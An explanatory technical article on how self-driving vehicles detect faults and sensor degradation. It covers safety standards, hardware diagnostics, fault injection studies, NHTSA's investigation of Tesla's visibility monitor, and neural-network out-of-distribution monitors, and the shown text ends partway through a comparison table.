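# Fault detection, graceful degradation and the limits of runtime monitoring in self-driving vehicles

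## How a self-driving system can fail, and what a monitor is for

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. In a driverless vehicle, nobody on board is responsible for watching the road, so when a sensor fails or the software stops tracking a pedestrian, the vehicle has to detect the problem and respond safely by itself. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the driving system during operation and raises an alarm when something appears to be wrong. The vehicle may then make a controlled stop or degrade gracefully, which means it keeps driving at a lower speed, with fewer functions or in a narrower range of conditions.

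### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road 60 m ahead.

The first stage is sensing, in which cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Perception turns these data into a list of objects, road features and free space, which should now include a pedestrian 60 m away, crossing at walking pace. Localisation estimates where the car is, usually on a detailed map, so that the system can tell, for example, whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane. Prediction estimates how the pedestrian will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, in this case slowing to a stop, and control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

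Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, represent the perception part of this chain as a graph of modules and outputs. In their simplest example, one module finds obstacles in lidar data, another finds them in camera images, and a third fuses the two lists. The graph helps show how a mistake spreads. If the fused list lacks the pedestrian, prediction has no movement to extend, planning holds the speed at 20 m/s, and control carries out that plan. The car hits the pedestrian even though every module after perception works correctly.

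### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Suppose a memory cell in the lidar flips and corrupts a calibration constant. This fault stays dormant until the software reads the cell. The distances the software then computes are errors, and the lidar fails when it sends them out, though many errors never cause a failure.

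Whether something is called a fault or a failure depends on the level of the system being described. The guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard known as ISO 26262, treat a component's failure as a fault of the larger system that contains it. The lidar's failure is therefore a fault of the perception system, and perception's failure is a fault of the vehicle.

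### Broken parts and inadequate designs

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. Car safety engineering has two standards based on a similar distinction.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which a component does not do what its designers meant it to do. Its scope excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, that is, how well they do their job when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with functional insufficiencies, in which every component works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Both kinds of trouble arise in perception and in localisation:

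| | Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lidar's photodetector loses sensitivity, and faint reflections from the pedestrian disappear | An intact camera and an intact neural network miss a dark coat against a dark road |
| Localisation | A wheel-speed sensor freezes, and the position estimate drifts | Satellite signals bounce off buildings, and a receiver in good order computes a position several metres off |

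The dusk light in the example is what safety engineers call a triggering condition. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how weather, lighting or a road feature can combine with a weakness already in the design to cause unintended behaviour. The weakness may have caused no harm in thousands of hours of daylight driving.

The two categories can overlap in practice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as scattering in fog to ISO 21448. But a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside belongs to both, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the division because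 developers must keep two sets of terms, activities and documents consistent. Antonante and colleagues use "fault" for both categories.

The distinction matters a lot for anyone building a monitor, though, because a malfunction often leaves evidence in the component, such as a missing message, a mismatched checksum or an out-of-range voltage, while a functional insufficiency may leave none. A neural network can run without error on working hardware and still return an object list that omits a pedestrian. The network's own confidence can't reliably reveal the error either. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. One of its examples is a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer images and then encounters people in winter clothes. A backup sensor does not help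 in that case, because the first sensor is working correctly.

### Who takes over

In supervised driver assistance, the fallback is the driver, who watches the road and is supposed to brake when the system does not. ISO 26262 accounts for this when grading risks by using controllability, which ISO defines as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved. These can include the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle. Without a driver, controllability in the dusk example depends largely on whether the pedestrian can jump clear.

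A driverless vehicle has to reach a safe state without a human taking over the driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It allows an operator on board or at a remote desk to ask the vehicle to stop, or to confirm a manoeuvre that the automated driving system (ADS) proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but not to drive the vehicle in either role. The ADS performs the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which brings the vehicle to a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition (MRC).

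A missed alarm can therefore have worse consequences in a driverless car than in a supervised one. In a supervised car, an attentive driver may see the pedestrian even if no warning sounds. A driverless car has no driver to notice a failure that the monitor misses, and even when the monitor detects a failure, the system has to respond with whatever parts still work.

### What a monitor decides

Ferreira and colleagues define a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system is violating particular safety properties and triggers corrective action. They say such monitors are typically simple because they must be highly reliable themselves. A monitor makes a yes-or-no decision many times a second. *EvoEye* (2026), a research monitor, collects its signals at 20 Hz. A monitor that decided at that rate would make 72,000 decisions in an hour of driving.

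Three quantities describe how good those decisions are:

- **Miss rate:** the share of real failures for which the monitor raises no alarm in time.
- **False alarm rate:** the share of correct operation on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Detection delay:** the time from the start of the failure to the alarm.

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more correct driving, so a miss rate means very little on its own. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for objects that a lidar detector has missed, sensibly reports false alarms across a range of target detection rates instead of at one favourable setting.

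A designer can suppress isolated false alarms by waiting for three positive decisions in a row, but at 20 Hz this delays the alarm by a further tenth of a second. Differences in warning time between methods can be much larger. In *EvoEye*'s comparison, a simple rule based on time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed) caught every violation in the test but gave only 1.1 seconds' warning. Another monitor gave 3.7 seconds' warning but missed 17 violations. A car travelling at 20 m/s would lose less than a quarter of its speed by braking gently for 1.1 seconds, so it could still have a serious crash after the simple rule's warning. However, a very early alarm may come before there is good evidence of danger.

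Engineers measure all these quantities after the event, using hand-labelled recordings or a simulator that supplies the true position of every pedestrian. The monitor in a moving car has no such reference. If a component could reliably supply one, the car could drive on that component's output and would not need the original perception system. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Antonante and colleagues observe that engineers can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing, but can test whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs. For example, lidar returns at 60 m where the camera's list shows empty road are evidence of an error, even if nobody can yet say which of the two is wrong.

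Ferreira and colleagues use an example to show why monitoring is harder on roads. A factory robot must not collide with a human, and its designers can express that goal as a rule comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle in a laser scan. A small program can check this rule without machine learning. On a road, the same laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. A car that stopped for every object would be close to useless. A camera image contains the information needed to tell pedestrians from vehicles, but extracting it takes a neural network, which is the component that needs monitoring.

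### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. The general condition is that detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than the time from the fault to the harm:

T(detect) + T(react) < T(harm)

ISO 26262 has a term for the window on the right, the fault tolerant time interval. For a car that responds by braking, the sum is easier to do in metres, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian and so pushes the moment of harm back. With speed v, delay t before the brakes act, deceleration a and distance D to the pedestrian, the car stops in time if

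v × t + v² / (2a) < D

Take the car at 20 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the most that the EU regulation wants a minimal risk manoeuvre to demand unless a severe failure calls for more. The stop takes 20 / 4 = 5 seconds and covers 400 / 8 = 50 m. During the delay the car is still doing 20 m/s, so each half second adds 10 m. If perception loses the pedestrian at 60 m, the outcomes are these:

| Delay before braking | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Speed on reaching the pedestrian | Deceleration needed to stop within 60 m |
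|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | stops 10 m short | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 60 m | stops with nothing to spare | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 70 m | 32 km/h | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 80 m | 46 km/h | 6.7 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 90 m | 56 km/h | 10.0 m/s² |

The regulation's assumed maximum deceleration for emergency manoeuvres is 6 m/s² in vehicles whose passengers are seated and belted. Braking this hard shortens the stop to 33 m and raises the tolerable delay from 0.5 to about 1.3 seconds, but the vehicle still travels 10 m during each half second of delay.

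The last column of the table is close to the measure in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which rates a missed object by the peak braking it forces on the car, given a reaction time, and a phantom object by the needless slowing it causes. On this scale, losing a pedestrian from the list for a second hardly matters at 200 m but matters a great deal at 60 m.

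Simulations suggest that quite short lapses in perception can use up the time available to avoid a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds during highway following. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller contributed to the problem by treating the vehicle ahead as a new object when it reappeared.

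*Dual Stress* (2026) tests whether acting on an alarm would have prevented the crash. It reruns 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and 82 of them no longer happen. This is encouraging evidence that the alarms came early enough, but weaker evidence that they identified the right moments to brake. Hard braking prevents many collisions whatever triggers it, and the experiment has no control in which the car brakes just as hard at times when no alarm fired.

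### How rare a fatal failure has to be

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. In a footnote to Annex II, point 7.1.1, the European Commission uses accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU to give an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing an ADS to market. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk when compared with similar transport services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but did not change the footnote.

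One death in ten million hours is one in roughly 1,140 years of non-stop driving by a single car. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would drive that many hours in under three years. Over those ten million hours, a monitor that decides 20 times a second would make about 720 billion decisions. The criterion covers every way the vehicle might kill someone, so failures that the monitor misses can account for only a fraction of that rate.

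## Detecting faults in computers, software and sensors

Engineers were checking electronics for faults long before self-driving cars, and the same checks still run at the lowest level of an ADS. They are fast and use few resources, and engineers can estimate how many faults they catch. But they detect only malfunctions, so they don't flag a working camera that can't see clearly because it is pointing into a low sun.

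### Checks on computers and messages

A watchdog timer detects when a program hangs. It uses a hardware counter that counts down to zero unless the program keeps resetting it. If the counter reaches zero, the hardware restarts the processor or signals a fault. A crude watchdog can miss a hang, because one small routine may keep resetting the counter while the main program is stuck. Better designs accept a reset only after the program has passed a series of checkpoints in the right order.

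A heartbeat applies the same idea between computers. A lidar unit might send a short message every 100 milliseconds, and the central computer might raise an alarm when three in a row are missing. At 20 m/s, the car travels 6 m in those 300 milliseconds.

Messages can also arrive damaged, late or twice. The sender therefore numbers each message and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. A jump in the numbering means that a message has gone missing, and a number that never changes means that the sender is repeating old data. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a randomly scrambled message passes about once in 65,536 times. The checksum only detects changes made after it was computed, so it will still match if the perception software left a pedestrian off the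 object list before sending it.

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word of data, typically 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a subset of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. When radiation flips a data bit, several check bits no longer match the data, and the combination of mismatches identifies the flipped bit, so the hardware can flip it back. The usual codes correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two.

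Lockstep designs can detect processor errors that protected memory cannot. Two processor cores run the same program on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs on every clock cycle. One core often runs a few cycles behind the other so that a brief voltage dip does not hit both at the same instruction. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so a pair can only stop or restart, whereas three cores can take a majority vote. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a processor that combines lockstep with error-correcting memory. The processor's maker announced in 2025 that it had won certification for the highest safety level in ISO 26262.

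Lockstep can't catch a software bug, because both cores will compute the same wrong answer. *SafeDSE* (2026), a tool for choosing safety architectures, therefore requires the designer to specify first which faults matter. Two of its patterns pair a component that does the work with one that checks it, and they differ only in whether the two run on the same core. Guarding against faults specific to a type of core or its compiler means running redundant copies on different types of core.

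A range check rejects an impossible reading, such as a road speed of 600 km/h, and a rate check rejects an impossible change between readings. If the speed reading falls from 72 to 20 km/h in a hundredth of a second, the car would have to be slowing at more than 1,400 m/s², so the reading must be wrong. A sensor that freezes at 72 km/h passes both checks, but engineers can detect the fault because the signal lacks the small random variation that a live signal always has. A slow drift is harder to detect.

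Some faults occur in circuits that the program rarely uses, and chips check for these by running test patterns at start-up or when idle. According to *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024), published tests for processors find between 92.2% and 98.2% of stuck-at faults, in which a wire stays permanently at 0 or 1.

### Diagnostic coverage and the hardware targets

Percentages like these are examples of diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's faults that a check detects and brings under control. The faults that remain occur at the residual rate:

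residual rate = raw rate × (1 − coverage)

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016), a paper reprinted in the engineering magazine *In Compliance*, works through an electric power steering example. The chip that drives the steering motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Some failures of this chip may make the motor turn the wheels by itself. A check compares the motor current with a plausible value and opens a relay to cut the power if the current is too high. The check has an estimated coverage of 90%, so the residual rate is 28 × 0.10 = 2.8 FIT. Coverage of 60% would leave 11.2 FIT, and 99% would leave 0.28.

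ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Each top-level requirement, such as "the steering must not move without a command", is a safety goal with its own level. As the chip maker Infineon explains, the 2018 edition has two metrics for how well a design copes with random hardware faults, with targets that depend on the level, and also requires evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. For ASIL D the numbers are these:

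| Measure | What it measures | Target for ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures | Estimated rate at which random hardware faults violate the safety goal | below 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the safety-related failure rate that cannot violate the goal on its own, because the fault is harmless or a check covers it | at least 99% |
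| Latent-fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault occurs | at least 90% |

The steering chip alone uses more than a quarter of the 10 FIT budget, and with 60% coverage it would exceed all 10. The budget also has to include the computer. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a ready-made control unit uses 3 FIT, leaving 7 for everything else.

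The EU's indicative figure for a whole automated vehicle is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Ten safety goals, each at its ASIL D limit, would reach that figure through hardware faults alone if every violation caused one death. Most violations would not, but these strict hardware targets still allow a failure rate that is not negligible.

The chip faults that the steering check covers, which total 25.2 FIT, are dangerous only if the check has already failed, for instance because the relay is stuck. Suppose the relay fails at a rate of 50 FIT and nobody tests it during the paper's assumed system life of 9,500 hours. By the end, the chance that it has failed is 50 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500, or about 0.05%. Multiplying this by 25.2 FIT gives about 0.012 FIT, but the result is this low only because the calculation treats the two faults as independent. If one in a hundred of the covered chip faults also disabled the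 relay, perhaps by overheating the same circuit board, the result would be 0.25 FIT, about twenty times higher. In Compliance warns against assuming that events are independent because the diagram shows them separately.

The raw rates are estimates too. Texas Instruments, another chip maker, lists the assumptions behind its figures. It assumes by default that half of all transient faults in digital logic are harmless, and it uses the neutron radiation at sea level in New York City, which is lower than what a car in the mountains receives.

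*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* requires a quantitative analysis to confirm that the hardware stays within its ASIL limit. One method is a fault tree, which uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of component failures cause the dangerous event. Most analyses under ISO 26262 consider combinations of at most two faults, but *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses automated model checking to handle larger ones. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome, or even impossible, on hardware as powerful as a self-driving car needs.

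According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), moving many functions into one central computer can help a vehicle detect faults and react to them faster by reducing communication delays, but it also makes that computer a single point of failure.

### Fault injection

Engineers often take a coverage figure from reference tables. They can test it by injecting faults, such as a flipped bit or a corrupted variable, and counting how often the system detects or survives them, but most injected faults have no notable effect.

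In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. Their tool, DriveFI, first injected faults at random. In 2,400 runs, it flipped bits in the results of instructions on NVIDIA's graphics processors. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed the driving commands, and none led to a dangerous situation. New sensor data replaced the corrupted values several times a second, and the filters that combine sensor data smoothed out much of the remaining error. Another 7.35% of the faults crashed or froze the software, failures that watchdogs and heartbeats catch. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these failures but did not test any.

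In the second method, DriveFI selected faults by their predicted effect on safety. For each frame of a simulated drive, it estimated the safety margin, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. It then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving system depends on the others, to predict how a given fault would change that margin. It kept the faults predicted to reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

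With 41 types of fault and 2,400 frames, one scenario had 98,400 possible injections. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would have taken 615 days. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Random injection | Bayesian selection |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 5,000 | 561 |
| Time | several weeks | under 4 hours to select, about 54 more to simulate |
| Dangerous situations | 0 | 460 |

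A dangerous situation here means the car came within a metre of the obstacle ahead or left its lane. The paper reports a 3,690-fold acceleration, but that figure counts only the four hours of selection. Including the simulations, the acceleration is about 250-fold.

The 460 faults that led to dangerous situations occurred in only 68 of 7,200 frames, typically when the system first registered a pedestrian or had just started to brake. Accidents involving a pedestrian made up 95% of the resulting hazards. This makes sense, since a corrupted throttle command does little harm when the road is empty.

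Neither column gives the probability that a real hardware fault will hurt someone. The selected faults forced whole variables to chosen values, and the study assumed that error-correcting codes protected all memory and caches. For continuous values without fixed limits, such as speed and position, the researchers only doubled or halved the reading, because the driving system might have detected anything larger as an error. Random injection caused no hazards in 5,000 independent trials, but the true share of hazardous faults could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at 95% confidence. If a large computer had 10,000 FIT of such faults, 0.06% would be 6 FIT, more than half the ASIL D budget.

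How long a fault lasts also matters. In one DriveFI run, the throttle value stayed wrong for 30 frames, and the car compensated by braking. In another run, a fault of the same length occurred when the car no longer had enough time to stop. The 2025 simulations of lidar attacks, in which the car ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, fit this pattern.

Seven years after DriveFI, Andreasyan and colleagues still find that brute-force fault injection on complex automotive chips takes prohibitive resources. They suggest reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which fault to inject next. Their paper is a research plan with no experiments, so DriveFI's numbers remain more informative, even though the driving software it tested is long out of date.

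### Sensors that work but cannot see

A blinded camera can pass every check described so far. It draws the normal current and sends its frames on time with the correct frame numbers and checksums. Even if every pixel is pure white, the values are within the permitted range, but a pedestrian would not be visible in the images. To detect this fault, a monitor has to examine the content of the measurements, and the method depends on the sensor.

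Dirt on a camera lens stays in the same place in the image as the car moves, so software can look for patches that do not change. Glare produces a large area of pixels at their maximum value, while fog lowers the contrast and blurs edges across the picture. Developers can also train a classifier on images that people have labelled as dirty, foggy or full of glare. Each of these visual signs can have a harmless cause. For example, a white lorry close ahead also fills the picture with bright, featureless pixels.

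Lidar emits its own light, which makes a blockage easier to detect. Dirt on the sensor's window reflects part of each pulse from almost zero distance and weakens the echoes from farther away. Missing echoes from the road surface can also indicate a blockage, although a wet road can cause them too by reflecting the pulses away from the sensor. Fog and dust create a cloud of weak echoes close to the car.

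Fog and dust affect radar much less, but wet snow or mud on its cover can absorb the signal. The main symptom is that the radar detects very little for many seconds. On an empty desert road this symptom is ambiguous, because a healthy radar would also detect very little there.

A knock in a car park can turn a sensor by a degree without damaging it. At 60 m, a one-degree error shifts an object's measured position sideways by about a metre, which may be enough to make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be at the kerb. Radar software can check the sensor's alignment against stationary objects, because a post at angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at v × cos θ, where v is the car's speed. At 20 m/s and 45 degrees, the post approaches at 14.1 m/s, and a one-degree error makes the measured speed differ by about 0.25 m/s from the speed calculated from the measured angle. The discrepancy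 becomes clear over hundreds of posts and parked cars. Camera software can check whether lane lines converge at the expected point in the image, and lidar software can check whether a flat road appears tilted.

A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings, while one with only cameras has to judge from the images themselves whether they are good enough.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

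US regulators have documented how one such monitor performed on public roads. The monitor is part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. FSD is driver assistance, not a driverless system, so the driver is the fallback. Topka (2025), director of the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pointed out to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

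Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The trade site Electrek reports that it did so against its own engineers' advice. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as part of the change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

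On 28 November 2023, a car using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla filed the required report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 based on four crashes. The count later rose to nine, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

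Tesla itself concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a fairly weak claim even for those three, and it implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a more fundamental fix, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. This appears to mean feeding the neural network raw sensor counts instead of a processed image. If so, it could well recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum value. It would also do little about fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

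On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Its second *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* summary (2026) raises concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because NHTSA selected them for having gone wrong and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system warned a driver in time and no crash followed. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of numerous Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the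 crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, has since requested the missing figures: the time from when the view is first obscured until the system recognises it, from recognition until the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. These intervals matter because the driver's reaction time is added to them. In the earlier example of the pedestrian 60 m ahead, a total delay of 1.5 seconds before braking meant an impact at 46 km/h.

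In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed and false alarms. It requests counts of correct and incorrect decisions for two versions of a component that Tesla calls "Vision Failsafe", along with their thresholds and the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and how much those changes increased missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers who are looking elsewhere need the warning most, and they can easily miss a silent yellow message.

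Tesla's public statements are harder to reconcile with its manuals. The letter cites a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks whether this and fourteen other examples are accurate.

In August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. Tesla's answer to the question about time intervals was still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, the investigation had led to no public finding and no recall.

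## Monitors that watch the perception network

Checks on hardware and sensors can't show whether the neural network has missed a pedestrian in a clear image, so engineers also build monitors for the network itself. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups these monitors by what they examine: the network's input image, the numbers inside the network, or its output.

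Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The pictures are usually tiny and come from public collections such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, or SVHN, which contains house numbers. In a typical test, researchers train a network on one collection, and the monitor has to flag pictures from another. Such pictures are called "out of distribution" because they come from a different source than the training data. Flagging them is much easier than monitoring perception on a road at dusk, so a monitor that does well on this test may still do badly in a car.

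### The image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If it has trained only on ordinary driving images, it should rebuild those well and do worse on, say, heavy rain at night. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

error = (1 / N) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

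N is the number of pixel values, three per pixel in a colour image.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, SelfOracle records the error during normal driving and fits a gamma distribution, a curve with a single hump and a long tail to the right. The designer chooses what share of normal frames may cause a false alarm, and the threshold is read from the fitted curve. In the paper's example, the curve has a mean error of about 0.038, and accepting false alarms on 1% of normal frames puts the threshold at about 0.065. On the road, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

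This method's weakness is that the autoencoder uses no information about the network it is supposed to protect. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that the two share only their training images, and Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks can learn different features from the same images. The perception network may therefore still fail on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds almost perfectly.

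### The activations

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. In the last few layers, images of the same class tend to produce similar lists. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses this similarity to measure how far a new image lies from the training data.

They first run the training images through the network and store the activations f(x) of a late layer. For each class c they compute the average, μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix S for all classes together, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and which of them vary together. The score for a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

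D(x) = minimum over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

S⁻¹ scales each deviation by how much variation is normal. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated to it, by 1. A deviation of 10 from the average adds 1 to D on the first activation and 100 on the second, whereas ordinary distance would count both equally.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The basic distance flagged 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's own confidence. Two refinements raised the distance method's rate to 96.4%. One combines distances from several layers. The other alters each image slightly to move it closer to its nearest class before measuring, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images better.

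A simpler method records the smallest and largest value that each neuron takes during training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. With either method, the designer must choose which layers to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues find no agreed guidance on this, because different layers work best on different data.

### The output

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1, and the simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these is too low:

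confidence = maximum over i of exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax discards useful information because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 10, 2 and 1. The network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 99.95%. If the logits for another image are 5, −3 and −4, the evidence for every class is weaker, but the confidence is still 99.95%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps the overall level:

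energy = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The two images above have energies of about −10 and −5, and the higher value suggests a less familiar image. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photo of a house number have almost the same confidence, 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ones, using energy instead of confidence reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed from 51% to 33%.

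That is a real improvement, but it still misses a third of them. Retraining the classifier with a large set of unusual images cut the share missed to 3.3%, but this changes the perception network, so engineers would have to test it again. *TriScore* (2026) still uses energy as one of its signals and corrects it for another bias. Some classes receive high logits whatever the image contains, so *TriScore* first subtracts each class's average logit.

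Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, include such ensembles among the ways of getting more realistic confidence values. A common measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

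H is the entropy, which is zero when a network gives one outcome a probability of 100%. If every network outputs a 50% chance of a pedestrian, each prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the predictions are identical, so the disagreement is 0. If half the networks output 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is about 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

Five networks need about five times the computation of one. A less demanding version runs a single network several times with different neurons switched off at random, but Ferreira and colleagues judge that approximations of this kind are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. The networks in an ensemble also share their training data. If that data contains too few pedestrians in dark coats, all five networks may miss one and classify the road as empty with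 high confidence.

No score is best in every case. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) compared 19 monitors on one small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For four of them, the table shows the chance, in percent, that the monitor gives a random unfamiliar image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Added noise | Higher contrast | Inverted colours | Rotation | Japanese characters |
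|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61 | 46 | 56 | 62 | 82 |
| Energy | 65 | 41 | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66 | 49 | 100 | 67 | 97 |
| GradNorm | 89 | 20 | 0 | 79 | 84 |

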